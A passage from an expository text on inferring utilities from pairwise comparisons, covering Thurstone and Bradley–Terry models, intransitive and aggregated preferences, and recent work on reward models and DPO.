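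With the normal link, the gaps are 0.61s and 1.18s, a ratio of about 1.9 instead of 2, and the predicted proportion for B over C is 96%. Telling the two links' predictions apart reliably would take more than a thousand answers about B and C. The choice of link hardly matters for these flats, because A is about two-thirds of the way from C to B with either link. It matters more when some preferences are nearly unanimous. If one alternative wins 90% of its comparisons with a rival and another wins 99.9%, the second gap is 3.1 times as large as the first with the logistic link and 2.4 times as large with the normal link.

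A bigger difference arises if some alternatives are harder to judge than others. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagines three handwriting samples, A, B and C, each better than the one before. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 units for A, 3 for B and 4.5 for C. B is 2 units better than A, and C is 3 units better than B. People choose B over A in 71% of comparisons, and C over B equally often. A learner that assumes equal noise would conclude that the two gaps are the same size, although the second is 50% larger.

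Comparing A with C would give the learner weak evidence about whether the noise is equal. Equal noise implies that people choose C over A in 86.6% of comparisons, while Thurstone's figures imply 84.5%. Thurstone later developed a way to estimate each item's noise and a criterion for deciding whether to assume it is equal, in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*.

In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu proved in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* that a learner can do without a specific link function if there are enough alternatives. Let p(a, b) be the probability that someone chooses a over b. Besides the requirement that p(a, b) and p(b, a) add up to 1, Debreu's theorem has two conditions:

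- If p(a, b) is at most p(c, d), then p(a, c) is at most p(b, d).
- There are no jumps. If one alternative beats a with a probability below q and another beats it with a probability above q, some alternative beats it with a probability of exactly q.

There is then a utility function for which larger probabilities always correspond to larger differences, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

For example, the learner could look for a flat that she chooses over C in 73% of her answers, then for another that she chooses over that one in 73%, and so on. If equal probabilities mean equal gaps in utility, every step is the same size. If it then takes two steps to get from C to A and one to get from A to B, the gap between C and A is twice the gap between A and B, whatever the link function. The learner would need a great many flats and would have to know the probabilities exactly. The assumption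 that equal probabilities mean equal gaps can also fail, as Thurstone's handwriting example shows.

### What the gaps measure

Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits, the gaps it infers may not measure how much someone cares. Suppose a renter is choosing between two flats that are identical except that one costs €5 a month less. She will choose the cheaper one every time, so the model would put an enormous gap between them, although €5 barely matters to her. Thurstone's full formula can handle this case. Her mood affects her view of both flats equally, so the correlation r is 1, the noise cancels out, and even a tiny difference in utility produces unanimous answers. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this because it assumes independent noise.

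The same assumption causes a well-known problem when people choose from more than two options. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its strength. If someone is equally likely to drive or to take a blue bus, and the bus company adds an identical red bus, the model predicts that she will drive only a third of the time. We would expect her to drive as often as before and split her bus journeys between the two colours.

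Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility*, point out that multiplying all the utilities and the amount of noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The learner therefore measures utility in units of noise. A person who doesn't care much and a person who isn't paying attention can give the same answers, and the learner would then fit the same utility gaps to both.

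Whether random choices reveal cardinal utility thus depends partly on what we want the numbers for. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) discuss several ways of deriving cardinal utility from choices, including this one, that appear in Patrick Suppes's work. They cautiously defend the idea that choices can reveal cardinal utility. The gaps in the flats example are what the learner needs to predict her future answers. But using them to decide whether she should give up A for a chance of B also requires assuming that the same numbers describe her attitude to risk.

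### Unanimous answers

If she chooses B over A ten times out of ten, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate of the utility gap between them. A gap of 1 gives those ten answers a probability of 4%, a gap of 3 gives 62%, and a gap of 5 gives 94%. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so it has no maximum.

Fang and colleagues describe the exact condition for a finite and unique best fit, which Lester Ford found in 1957. For every way of dividing the alternatives into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. The comparisons B ≻ A and A ≻ C are consistent, but they don't satisfy this condition because nothing has beaten B, so they have no finite best fit. If she adds C ≻ B, her answers become contradictory, but the condition holds and the best fit gives all three flats the same utility.

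The usual remedy is regularization, which penalizes large utilities. For example, we can subtract (λ/2)(u(A)² + u(B)²) from the log-likelihood, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to giving each utility an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The table shows the result for ten unanimous answers.

| λ | Fitted gap between B and A | Predicted probability of choosing B |
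|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 3.91 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 5.83 | 99.7% |

There is now always an estimate, but when the answers are this one-sided, its size depends mostly on λ, the strength of the penalty. Li and Xu make the same point about regularization in general. A large fitted gap may therefore mean only that the developer chose a weak penalty.

### Disconnected comparisons

If the comparison graph is in separate pieces, the learner can add any amount to all the utilities in one piece without changing the likelihood. Flat D is a piece by itself because she has never compared it with anything. Regularization would give D a utility of 0, but that number would come entirely from the penalty.

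Shared features solve this problem, as they did for the flats in London and Paris, but the estimates can still be infinite. A finite and unique best fit exists only if every set of weights, other than all zeros, scores at least one preferred alternative below the one it beat. For B ≻ A and A ≻ C, weights of 1 and 1 put both preferred flats ahead, so repeatedly doubling the weights keeps raising the likelihood.

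Asking more questions usually helps with both problems. If the learner compares random pairs from 1,000 flats, it needs about 3,450 different pairs, under 1% of the total, before the graph is likely to be connected. Fang and colleagues report that the number of pairs needed to estimate every utility accurately grows with the number of alternatives at the same rate as the number needed to connect the graph, although it may be several times larger. For shared features and any fixed list of questions, Li and Xu derive a similar threshold above which a finite fit very probably exists. This threshold depends on which questions are on the list, so a short questionnaire may not reach it.

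### Assuming less about the noise

In 1975 the economist Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which does not need a link function. It assumes only that the person is more likely to choose the alternative with the higher utility. The amount of noise can differ from pair to pair, as it does in Thurstone's handwriting example.

The learner chooses the weights that put the most comparisons in the right order. This is the same as reversing the fewest comparisons, but justifying it no longer requires the person answering to have the same chance of making a mistake on every question. If she chooses B over A in 73% of her answers and A over C in 88%, any weight w between 5/11 and 4/7 puts the most comparisons in the right order.

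Because the estimator assumes so little, it does not use the difference between choice probabilities of 73% and 88%. Its only information about the spacing of utilities comes from the formula for utility, and it needs comparisons between alternatives with many different combinations of features to narrow down the weights. It also converges more slowly than maximum likelihood, needing about eight times as much data to halve the typical error, rather than four. A learner that assumes the logistic link gets more information from the same answers, but its estimates can be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

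Fang and colleagues mention a recent compromise, a model that keeps the assumption that only utility differences matter and leaves the link function open.

### When no utilities fit the probabilities

A person's choice probabilities may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose she chooses B over A in 73% of her answers, A over C in 88%, and B over C in 90%. Her choices give a consistent order (B, then A, then C) and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But under the model, the odds of choosing B over C equal the odds of B over A times the odds of A over C. These are about 2.7 and 7.3, so the odds of B over C should be about 20, or a probability of 95%, but her 90% gives odds of 9.

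Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure by adding the log-odds around a triangle. The log-odds for B over A, A over C and C over B are 0.99, 1.99 and −2.20, which sum to 0.79. If the probabilities came from utilities, the sum would be 0. The sum is the curl from the Hodge decomposition, with log-odds in place of strengths of preference. Wills and colleagues average its square over random triangles and prove that this average is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

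Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give an equivalent condition in terms of the data. For each pair of answers y and y′ to a prompt, they take the ratio of how often y beats y′ in the data to how often y′ beats y. The model fits if and only if there is a positive function h for which this ratio equals h(y)/h(y′) for every pair.

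They also show that data satisfy the condition if the developer draws winners from one distribution and losers independently from another. The table shows an example with the flats.

| Flat | Share of winners | Share of losers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |

B beats A in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the data, and A beats B in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. B therefore wins 75% of their comparisons, as the model predicts for strengths of 3 and 1. Each flat's utility is the logarithm of its ratio.

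Pukdee and colleagues suggest that developers use this as a check. If someone produced each winning answer by editing the losing one, the two are far from independent, and the model may not suit the data. But dependence doesn't prove that the model fails. A developer who compares only similar answers also makes winners and losers dependent, but this changes how often each pair appears, not who wins, so the ratio condition can still hold.

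### The nearest Bradley–Terry model

When no utilities fit, training still produces some. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities, where the distance for a pair with true probability p and predicted probability q is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. Training minimizes its average over the pairs in the data, so more frequent pairs get more weight.

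If the learner asks the person with proportions of 73%, 88% and 90% about each pair equally often, the closest model puts B's utility 0.85 above A's and A's 1.74 above C's.

| Comparison | True proportion | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 73% | 70% |
| A over C | 88% | 85% |
| B over C | 90% | 93% |

The learner recovers the right order, but each of its predictions is off by 3 percentage points, however much data it collects. The utilities also depend on which questions it asks. If it never asks the person to compare B and C, it can match the other two proportions exactly, with gaps of 1 and 2, and it will predict that the person chooses B over C 95% of the time. Two learners could therefore recover different utilities from the same person even if both calculate correctly.

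Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 16 items. They generated one set of comparisons from a Bradley–Terry model and another from altered probabilities that still had that model as their closest Bradley–Terry fit. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned utilities were close to the predicted ones in both cases. The average error in the probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct and 6.6 when it wasn't.

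A more flexible network doesn't remove this error. Wills and colleagues divide the excess loss of a trained model into three parts, due to the limits of the network, the limited amount of data, and the triangle sums. Larger networks can make the first part as small as we like, and more data reduces the second, but the third remains as long as the network gives each answer a single number.

### Margin and connectivity

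Pukdee and colleagues identify two things that determine how quickly a learner gets the order right when the model is correct. One is the margin, the difference between two items' utilities. If A's utility is 0.1 above C's, a small error in either estimate can reverse their order, but if it is 2 above, only a large error can. In an experiment, the researchers spread the true utilities out evenly without changing their order, and the learner became more accurate, especially with few comparisons.

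The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the test pairs, the ones the learner will face later. Connectivity is low when two possible utility functions agree on nearly all the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, because the training data then do little to distinguish them. If the alternatives' utilities are unrelated, connectivity depends on how easily the comparison graph can be split into separate pieces, and it is zero if the graph is already disconnected.

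The goals of large margins and high connectivity can conflict. Comparing excellent answers with terrible ones gives large margins but teaches the learner little about the answers in between. When the losing answers were always very weak or very strong, both connectivity and accuracy fell. Selecting losing answers to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large enough.

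They then trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different real dataset, and tested all four models on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

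Pukdee and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have low connectivity because they emphasize comparisons related to safety, while the test covers more general requests. The results mostly fit the theory, but they cover only four datasets, and HH-RLHF has slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF despite its larger margin and higher connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model rather than people.

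### Does a lower loss mean a better order?

A developer who trains on comparisons usually wants the right order, but minimizes the logistic loss because it is much easier to work with than a count of mistakes. The logistic loss is then called a surrogate loss, meaning one used in place of another. Two papers from 2026 examine whether minimizing the logistic loss also minimizes the number of mistakes, and their results seem at first to conflict.

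Wills and colleagues use a standard result from classification. If a function's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by δ, the share of comparisons it gets right is at most √(2δ) below the best possible share, so the gap shrinks to zero as δ does. If δ is 0.01, for instance, the gap is at most about 14 percentage points.

The bound is about Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the utility of an answer depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original model was. The trained model therefore gets a comparison right if training raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Wills and colleagues note that the preferred answer may still be less likely than the other, and that both may have become less likely than before training.

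*Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves that no such guarantee is possible for neural networks if we compare a network with the best one in its class. The argument uses two nearly identical answers, such as near-synonyms. Suppose no network in the class can make the answers' utilities differ by more than 0.001. The best network orders them correctly and has a loss of 0.6926. A network that gives every answer the same utility has a loss of 0.6931, but under the paper's rule for ties it gets this comparison wrong. If the data consist only of this pair, the two networks differ by 0.0005 in loss and by 100 percentage points in accuracy.

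The two results are compatible because they measure excess loss from different baselines. Wills and colleagues compare a function with the best of all functions, including those that no network could represent. In the synonym example, that best function has zero loss, so δ is 0.69 and the bound on accuracy is above 100%, which makes it uninformative. Mohri and Zhong's example is also extreme. Developers rarely train only on synonyms, and confusing two answers with the same meaning does little harm.

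They remedy this by requiring a margin γ, replacing the loss for a utility difference d with the loss for d − γ. This restores a guarantee, with an extra term for how far the network falls short of the margin. A fixed margin would force the network to give synonyms different utilities, so they propose margins that grow with the difference in meaning. In their experiments, this method outperformed DPO and another common method, with a win rate of 58.5% in direct comparisons of the answers. The problem disappears when the set of comparisons is finite and contains no contradictions, because a network that can scale up its utilities can then reach any margin.

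With a margin, however, the gaps are no longer log-odds. Fitting the proportions of 73% and 88% with γ = 1 gives gaps of 1.64 and 2.87 instead of 1 and 2. The order is the same, but A moves closer to the midpoint between C and B.

### Winning more often with a worse average

Comparisons can mislead a learner even when the person judges every one correctly, if the alternatives produce random results.

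*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of ranking robot-control programs by how much of a task each completes. The first program scores 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, for an average of 0.85. The second scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. If a judge compares one attempt by each program and prefers the higher score, the second program wins whenever it scores 1, which is 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks the second program above the first.

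The model fits these two programs perfectly. A utility difference of 0.85 gives the correct probability of 70%, and there is no third program whose comparisons with these two could reveal a problem. The fitted utilities correctly describe which program is more likely to win. They mislead only if someone reads them as a ranking of average performance.

Badithela and colleagues simulated these two programs along with a third that succeeds 30% of the time. As the number of comparisons grew, the Bradley–Terry method became more confident in the wrong order, even with a correction designed to limit false conclusions. Ranking the programs by their average scores gave the right order.

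Badithela and colleagues recommend this for robots, whose progress on a task people can score directly. On real data from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robot programs, Bradley–Terry rankings also changed as more results came in. In one ranking of 15 programs, the fourth-place program had only 8 comparisons, and its estimated utility was 0.43 with a margin of error of 0.74. That problem comes from small samples, not from erratic programs. Badithela and colleagues also call some of these rankings incorrect because they disagree with the average scores, but the people comparing the programs may have cared about something the scores leave out, such as how smoothly the robot moved.

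When nobody can score results directly, the learner can show a judge the full record of both programs and ask which she would rather use. She is then comparing two lotteries, rather than the two prizes she would compare if she saw one attempt by each program. If her utility is the score itself, she would choose the steady program every time.

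## Can one utility function represent what people prefer?

The methods above treat comparisons that don't fit a utility function as the result of errors or noise, but such comparisons can also result from the way someone chooses. Suppose the person looking for a flat follows a rule. If one flat scores more than 3 points higher for space, she takes it. Otherwise she takes the one closer to work.

A has 3 points more space than B, and B has 3 points more than C. In both comparisons she goes by closeness, so she picks B over A and C over B. But A has 6 points more than C, so there she goes by space and picks A. Her answers, B ≻ A, C ≻ B and A ≻ C, form the same cycle as before. This time she has made no mistake, and she would give the same answers tomorrow.

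### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Tversky (1969) looked for people who choose like this. He called the rule a lexicographic semiorder and designed five gambles to elicit it. Each gamble offers a chance of a prize and otherwise pays nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
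| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as the black part of a disc, without a number, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. He expected some people to choose between neighbours by the prize, but between a and e, the two gambles furthest apart, by the chance of winning.

Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and the eight whose choices showed this pattern came back for five weekly sessions. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%. But the same student chose e over a 85% of the time.

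Tversky tested weak stochastic transitivity. Unlike the strong version, it requires only that someone who chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time also chooses x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight students violated it, five of them significantly by his test. In a second experiment, 15 students selected from 36 compared college applicants on three qualities. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% he would have expected from random variation around transitive preferences. One student who saw his own cycles said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when he heard the rule, he thought it was a reasonable way to choose.

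A person's choices can also form a cycle when they use all the information. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares two alternatives one feature at a time, turns each difference into an advantage for one of them, and adds up the advantages. Suppose an advantage in space counts as the cube of the difference, and an advantage in closeness counts as 30 times the difference.

| Pair | Advantage in space | Advantage in closeness | Choice |
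|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 27 for A | 120 for B | B |
| B and C | 27 for B | 30 for C | C |
| A and C | 216 for A | 150 for C | A |

Tversky proved that with three or more features, choices of this kind are always transitive only if the advantage on each feature is proportional to the difference on that feature. The model then reduces to an ordinary utility function that adds up the features.

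### A different order each day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that data like Tversky's don't show that anyone's preferences are intransitive. They imagine a student who meets his supervisor three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her choices across days.

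They therefore test a weaker claim, that a person has some transitive order every time she chooses, but not always the same one. This still limits the proportions. If she prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time, at least one of these preferences is missing at most 20% of the time, so she must prefer x to z at least 80% of the time. In general,

P(x ≻ y) + P(y ≻ z) − P(x ≻ z) ≤ 1

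With up to five alternatives and no ties, any proportions that satisfy all inequalities of this form can come from a mixture of transitive orders.

The student who usually chose e over a broke one of these inequalities. He chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. But with 20 answers per pair, an excess of that size can easily arise by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly. In 107 sets of data from other studies, in which many people had each made a few choices, they found four significant violations, about what chance would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 people, whom they did not select in advance. Only one person violated the inequalities significantly,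 doing so with two of the three sets.

But passing this test doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive. The supervisor's proportions just satisfy the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone whose true preferences form a cycle, but who answered a third of the questions wrongly, would produce the same proportions and also pass.

Later studies have found more evidence of real cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications with Bayesian methods, which compare how well rival models predict the data. For three of Tversky's eight students, the researchers found strong evidence against both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture of transitive orders. They also report that earlier Bayesian analyses of the replications found strong evidence against the mixture for about a quarter of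 the participants. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choices to separate preferences from noise. They concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity in two datasets were genuine.

Experimenters can make cycles more likely by choosing the right lotteries. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes in euros:

- X pays 2, 4 or 9.
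- Y pays 1, 6 or 8.
- Z pays 3, 5 or 7.

Lotteries X, Y and Z each pay €5 on average. If we draw a prize from each independently, X pays more than Y with probability 5/9, Y pays more than Z with probability 5/9, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preferences.

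*Risky decision making* questions such evidence because transitive models could also explain the data in several well-known studies. Most of these experiments also used options that the researchers had designed to produce cycles, so they are weak evidence of how often people have cyclic preferences about flats. Either explanation is still a problem for a single fixed utility function. If the supervisor's order changes from day to day, the student needs a function that takes her location as an input, and he can't fit one unless he records where she taught.

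### A missing preference is not a tie

A person may also have no preference between two alternatives without being indifferent between them. Suppose she can't decide between flat A, which is large, and flat D, which is close to work. If she were indifferent, any small improvement to D should make her prefer it to A. We can test this by offering her flat G, which is slightly larger than D and just as close to work. If she prefers G to D but still can't decide between G and A, then she was not indifferent between A and D. Philosophers call such alternatives incomparable.

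A single utility function can't represent these preferences. It assigns each option a number, so either one of A and D has a higher utility or the two are equal. If they were equal, G would have to be better than A.

In most experiments and most training data for AI systems, people have to pick one of two options, which hides cases where they have no preference. Regenwetter and colleagues criticize Tversky's experiment for forcing this choice. Some of his gambles were so similar that people may have had no preference between them, and when people choose each option about half the time, a cycle can easily appear by chance.

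*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why someone may be unable to choose. In its example, a person has to say which of two things a runaway trolley should spare. She may be unable to choose between her mother and a thousand strangers because she has strong reasons to spare each, or between an old sandwich and a plastic bag because she has hardly any reason to spare either. If she has to choose anyway, her answer looks the same in both cases.

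In one model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting her family, each with its own complete ranking of the options. In simulations, a learner needed to ask such people considerably fewer questions when they could report that they were undecided. These reports help because they show that the priorities favoring each option are roughly balanced, or that neither side matters much.

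Some priorities don't show up in comparisons of single cases. Suppose that in each of two cases, a hospital must choose between treating a man and a woman with equal medical need, and someone wants one man and one woman to be treated. If we ask her only about the first case, she has no reason to prefer either patient, because the right choice depends on who is treated in the second. The example of the delivery robot that had to stay on one side has the same structure. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can completely erase the most extreme priorities of this kind, so a learner can't detect them even if it allows for the possibility that they exist.

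### Consistent people, inconsistent majorities

Reward models usually learn from many people at once. Suppose three flatmates, Kim, Lee and Max, have to choose a flat together.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | B | A | C |
| Lee | A | C | B |
| Max | C | B | A |

Kim, Lee and Max each have a consistent ranking, but their majority preferences form a cycle. Kim and Max prefer B to A, Kim and Lee prefer A to C, and Lee and Max prefer C to B. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and the supervisor's choices are an example of it with days in place of people.

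A majority cycle like this couldn't happen if everyone's utility were a weighted average of space and closeness. As the weight on space increases, each pair of flats swaps order at most once. So with an odd number of people, the majority always agrees with the person whose weight on space is in the middle, and her ranking has no cycles. Lee's order would need negative weights, so Lee must care about something besides space and closeness. With three features, majorities can cycle even if everyone's weights are positive.

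### What training does with mixed answers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when a learner fits one utility function to answers that depend on information it doesn't have. The paper calls this information hidden context. Examples are who gave the answer, what instructions that person had, and what day it was.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparison data provably ranks the alternatives by their Borda count, a score from a voting rule. An alternative's Borda count is the average probability that it wins a comparison with another alternative. The result assumes that the data include every pair equally often and that the model can assign each alternative any utility.

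This is because each alternative's expected wins equal its observed wins at the best fit, as described earlier. If x has a higher utility than y, the model predicts that x will win more often than y against every other alternative and will beat y more than half the time. So x must have more wins in the data.

For example, suppose 60% of renters rank the flats A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

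| Flat | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority of renters prefers flat A to each of the others, but flat B has the highest Borda count. The fitted model gives B a utility 0.31 higher than A's, and A a utility 1.24 higher than C's. It therefore predicts that 58% of renters would choose B over A, but 40% do. If the comparisons had not included C, the model would have ranked A first.

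B may or may not be the better choice for the renters as a whole. The next table shows two sets of utilities that both produce exactly these comparisons.

| Flat | Case 1: the 60% | Case 1: the 40% | Case 1: average | Case 2: the 60% | Case 2: the 40% | Case 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 9.4 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 3.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

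B has the highest average utility in case 1. In case 2, the majority cares much more about getting its favourite, so A has the highest average utility. The learner ranks B first in both cases because the data is the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that learns only from such comparisons can always rank alternatives by average utility, even with unlimited data.

They give an example of how this could do harm, in which a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions and asks its users which answers they prefer. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information adds 10 to the utility of each of the 20% of users who need it and subtracts 1 from everyone else's. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of users prefer answers without it, so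 the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Comparisons give the same order as average utility if the hidden differences add the same kind of independent noise to every alternative. The two orders can differ when some alternatives divide people more than others.

Average utility isn't obviously the right standard, either. It gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. It also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, which comparisons don't provide.

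The Borda count also rewards people for lying. If the renters who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, then B's Borda count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A now wins with 60%.

### What disagreement can mean

Suppose half of the answers favour flat A and half favour flat D. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that very different situations could produce this result:

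- Everyone wavers, and each person would pick A on some days and D on others.
- Half of the people firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer D.
- Nobody has a preference, and people pick at random because they have to answer.

In the first situation, the learner could average out the noise. In the second, it should make different recommendations to different people. In the third, it should ask something else or allow people not to answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the learner can't work out which of these to do from anonymous answers to a forced choice, however many it collects. It can learn only how strongly the answers favour one side on average. For example, if 70% of answers favour B over A, as many as 60% of all answers could come from people with no preference. Half of those would go to B by chance, and the remaining 40% of all answers would be real preferences for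 B.

The learner could distinguish all three situations by making two changes to the questions, but it needs both. First, it can ask the same people twice and compare how often a person disagrees with herself to how often two different people disagree. Any gap between the two rates comes from lasting differences between people. Second, it can let people say that they have no preference and count how many do. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on artificial data, and their method assumes that someone's second answer does not depend on her memory of the first. Tversky mixed in other gambles to prevent people from relying on memory.

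Describing the alternatives in more detail may help, but it can also expose contradictions in people's preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into a part that comes from treating different answers as the same and a part that comes from preferences no single function can match.

In their example, a prompt has three answers. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. Suppose the model's features don't distinguish the first answer from the third. Together, these two win half of their comparisons with the second, so equal utilities match every win rate the features can distinguish, and all of the loss comes from the missing detail. If the features distinguish all three answers, equal utilities are still the best fit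 and the total loss is the same, but all of it now comes from the contradiction in the cycle.

Dong and colleagues prove that as the features become more detailed, a lower bound on the first part falls while a lower bound on the second rises. In experiments with data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at a medium level of detail. But a model with more detailed features can ignore the extra detail, so the lowest loss it could reach is never higher. When more detail raised the total, the likely reason is that training did not find the best function, for example because there was too little data.

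### Using more than one number

A learner can give each alternative a distribution of utilities instead of a single utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, a neural network predicts a mean and a standard deviation σ for each alternative, and Thurstone's formula for uncorrelated noise turns them into the probability that one alternative beats another. A large σ suggests that people disagree about the alternative or judge it by different standards. Because the distributions are normal, the alternative with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so this version can't represent a cycle of majorities. Another version gives a probability to each of several utility levels and can represent cycles, as the lotteries X, Y and Z show.

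The researchers tested both versions on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others had chosen the less harmful one. The data did not show which criterion each person had used. They then measured how often each model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. An ordinary reward model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The version with several utility levels did so for 13.4% when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions, which penalizes answers that are good by one standard and terrible by another. Without that penalty, the same model did so for 32.1%. With the penalty, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

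The learner could also use several utility functions, one for each person, group or priority. It can then rank x above y only if every function does, and treat them as incomparable if the functions rank them differently. For example, with weights on space of 0.47 and 0.55, both functions put G above D, but one puts A above both and the other puts it below both. With a function for each group, the learner can recommend B to some renters and A to others. However, this requires knowing which answers reflect the same person, group or priority, and it leaves fewer answers for learning each function.

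General preference models give up utility functions altogether and assign a score to each pair. Each alternative x gets a list of numbers v(x), and the score for x against y is

s(x, y) = v(x)ᵀ W v(y), where Wᵀ = −W

The learner turns the score into a probability with the logistic function. The condition on the matrix W, called skew-symmetry, ensures that s(y, x) = −s(x, y), so the probabilities for the two sides add up to 1. With two numbers per alternative, the simplest choice of W gives

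s(x, y) = v₂(x)v₁(y) − v₁(x)v₂(y)

If v(x) is (1, u(x)), the score is u(x) − u(y), as in the Bradley–Terry model. If v(x) is a point on a circle of radius 1, the score is the sine of the angle from y to x, so x beats y when x is less than half a turn ahead of y. With C at 0°, A at 120° and B at 240°, A beats C, B beats A, and C beats B. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 gives each winner a probability of two-thirds, which matches the votes of Kim, Lee and Max.

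The circle also shows a weakness. A fourth flat that beat all three would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each, but the three are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists of numbers make room for such a winner in some cases, but that for any fixed length there are cycles that leave no room. They therefore add an ordinary utility function r:

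s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + v(x)ᵀ W v(y)

A flat that everyone loves can now have a high r even if preferences among the other flats form a cycle. The two parts play the same roles as the parts of the Hodge decomposition. Huang and colleagues report that this model outperformed both the Bradley–Terry model and the general preference model on the benchmark RewardBench 2, with a gain of 1.23% for one small language model.

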